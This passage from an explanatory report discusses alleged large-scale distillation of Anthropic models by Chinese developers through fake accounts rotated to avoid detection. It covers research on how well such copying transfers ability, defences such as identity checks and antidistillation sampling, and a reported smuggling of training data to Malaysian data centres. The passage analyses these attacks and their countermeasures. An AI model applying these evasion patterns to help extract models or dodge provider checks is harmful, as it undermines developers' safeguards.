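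Kratsios made the same charge against Moonshot in July, saying it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and had kept changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Moonshot did not comment on this either.

All of Anthropic's counts rest on its own logs and judgement about who was behind the accounts. It competes with the companies it accuses and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, only Anthropic could see the traffic, and fake accounts on this scale are hard to explain as ordinary use.

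### How much ability a copy picks up

Early research suggested that training a model on another model's answers improves its style more than its ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the trained models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge and skill, except on the kinds of task that the copied answers covered well.

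Later results with reasoning models were much stronger. In January 2025 DeepSeek published an experiment in which it used its own R1 model to write most of about 800,000 training examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained on these examples, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved only 47 per cent.

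These findings are compatible. Copying seems to work well for a skill that the examples cover thoroughly, if the weaker model already has most of the background knowledge. It works badly for acquiring broad knowledge.

Judging by DeepSeek's experiment, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are too few to explain much of a leading model's ability. Alibaba's alleged 151 million are nearly 190 times the number of examples needed to pass on R1's mathematical ability, enough to cover many skills. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. Some may have been failed attempts or tests, and a developer can also use a strong model to grade its own model's work, which teaches that model something different.

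Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on a large scale also requires advanced chips. This is true of training the underlying model and of reinforcement learning, but the calculation for the 32-billion-weight model suggests that the argument is weak for the copying itself.

### Making copying harder

The number of accounts makes detection difficult. If Alibaba's 29 million exchanges were spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and about 80 days, each account would have sent roughly 15 requests a day, no more than a busy office worker might send. A company has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as similar questions, shared payment details or activity that rises and falls together.

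Anthropic says it looks for such patterns automatically and shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies. It has also tightened identity checks for the types of account that fraudsters used most, including student and start-up accounts. This applies know-your-customer practice to models instead of chips, and it has the difficulty Ansari describes. Strict checks on every small account would drive away honest customers, but lax checks keep the cost of a fake identity very low.

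Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown customers a summary of its reasoning models' working instead of the full text, partly for competitive reasons. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) altered a model's choice of words so that its written reasoning would impair a model trained on it. Stronger protection made the original model less accurate. Both methods also affect honest customers, who get less explanation or slightly worse answers.

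None of these measures can recover answers that a rival already has. A developer can end the rival's access by closing a stolen account, but the collected text remains useful until better models make it obsolete. Since leading models now improve within months, a rival that relied on copying would have to keep copying, which would give its victims more chances to detect it.

### Eighty terabytes by plane

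In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it back to China.

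A suitcase compares well with a network link:

| Route | Time to move 80 TB | Average data rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100-megabit link | 74 days | 0.1 gigabits per second |
| 1-gigabit link | 7.4 days | 1 gigabit per second |
| Four suitcases, with two days for copying | 3 days | 2.5 gigabits per second |
| Four suitcases, travel only | 1 day | 7.4 gigabits per second |
| 10-gigabit link | 18 hours | 10 gigabits per second |

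Larger drives raise the data rate without making the luggage heavier. Sixty 30 TB drives hold 1,800 TB. If the trip and the copying took a week, the average rate would still be 24 gigabits per second. Companies have moved data this way for years, and Amazon used to offer its cloud customers a lorry that could carry 100,000 TB.

Drives carried in a suitcase suit work that moves data once in each direction, with training data going in and a finished model coming out. They take too long to arrive to replace a network link between training sites. Even with DiLoCo, a daily courier would leave each site to train alone for 8,640 ten-second steps between exchanges, compared with about 500 in the original experiments.

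Customs officers have little chance of stopping such a trip, because carrying hard drives is legal and airport staff can't tell training data from personal videos. A data centre can control what enters and leaves its building, as the proposals for sealed buildings assume, but a commercial one has no reason to refuse data from a customer who has paid to use its servers. A treaty verifier who taps every outgoing cable would also have to record the contents of any drives carried in or out.

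The engineers still needed to rent the servers. If each held eight H100s, the 300 servers would total about 38 million points, more than three times the threshold in the November rule. Today the rental would need a licence regardless of how the data arrived. Rental contracts are easier to control than drives carried in luggage, provided that the data centre knows who its customer is.

### Shell companies, privacy and lost business

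The Malaysian data centre may not have known that its customer was Chinese-owned. According to the Journal, the Chinese company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up a Malaysian company with three local citizens as directors as checks on customers tightened. The November rule is meant to uncover such arrangements by requiring information about the customer's ultimate parent, but a data centre can trace ownership only as far as the records go. Banks have asked similar questions for decades, with more staff and heavier penalties, and money launderers still use shell companies. A newly founded company that wants hundreds of advanced servers is unusual enough to deserve a second look, but one that wants ten is not.

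The rule does not reach every provider. It covers only chips under American export law, so a data centre full of Huawei chips can serve anyone. A dealer who already rents out smuggled Nvidia chips inside China has no licence to lose. Both kinds of provider are small compared with the legal market abroad, but they would gain customers if the rule worked well everywhere else.

Identity checks on large rentals reduce most customers' privacy only slightly, since the provider already has their names and bills. The loss is greater if providers must also report what the chips are doing, or if governments extend the checks to everyone who uses a model. Foreign companies may object even to the basic checks, because they let an American agency learn who is building large AI systems in their country.

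Critics also question the evidence for the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not explain why it chose each of the five countries, or show that requiring more licences would work better than enforcing the existing ones. Honest data centre operators there now face paperwork and delays that competitors in neighbouring countries avoid. The sums at stake are large. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed alone, though investigators suspect that some of those chips went to China.

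China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are added up to be among the main issues. How much business the data centres lose will depend mostly on BIS's licensing decisions. Because BIS judges each application separately, the same rule could end most Chinese rentals or let many continue under supervision.
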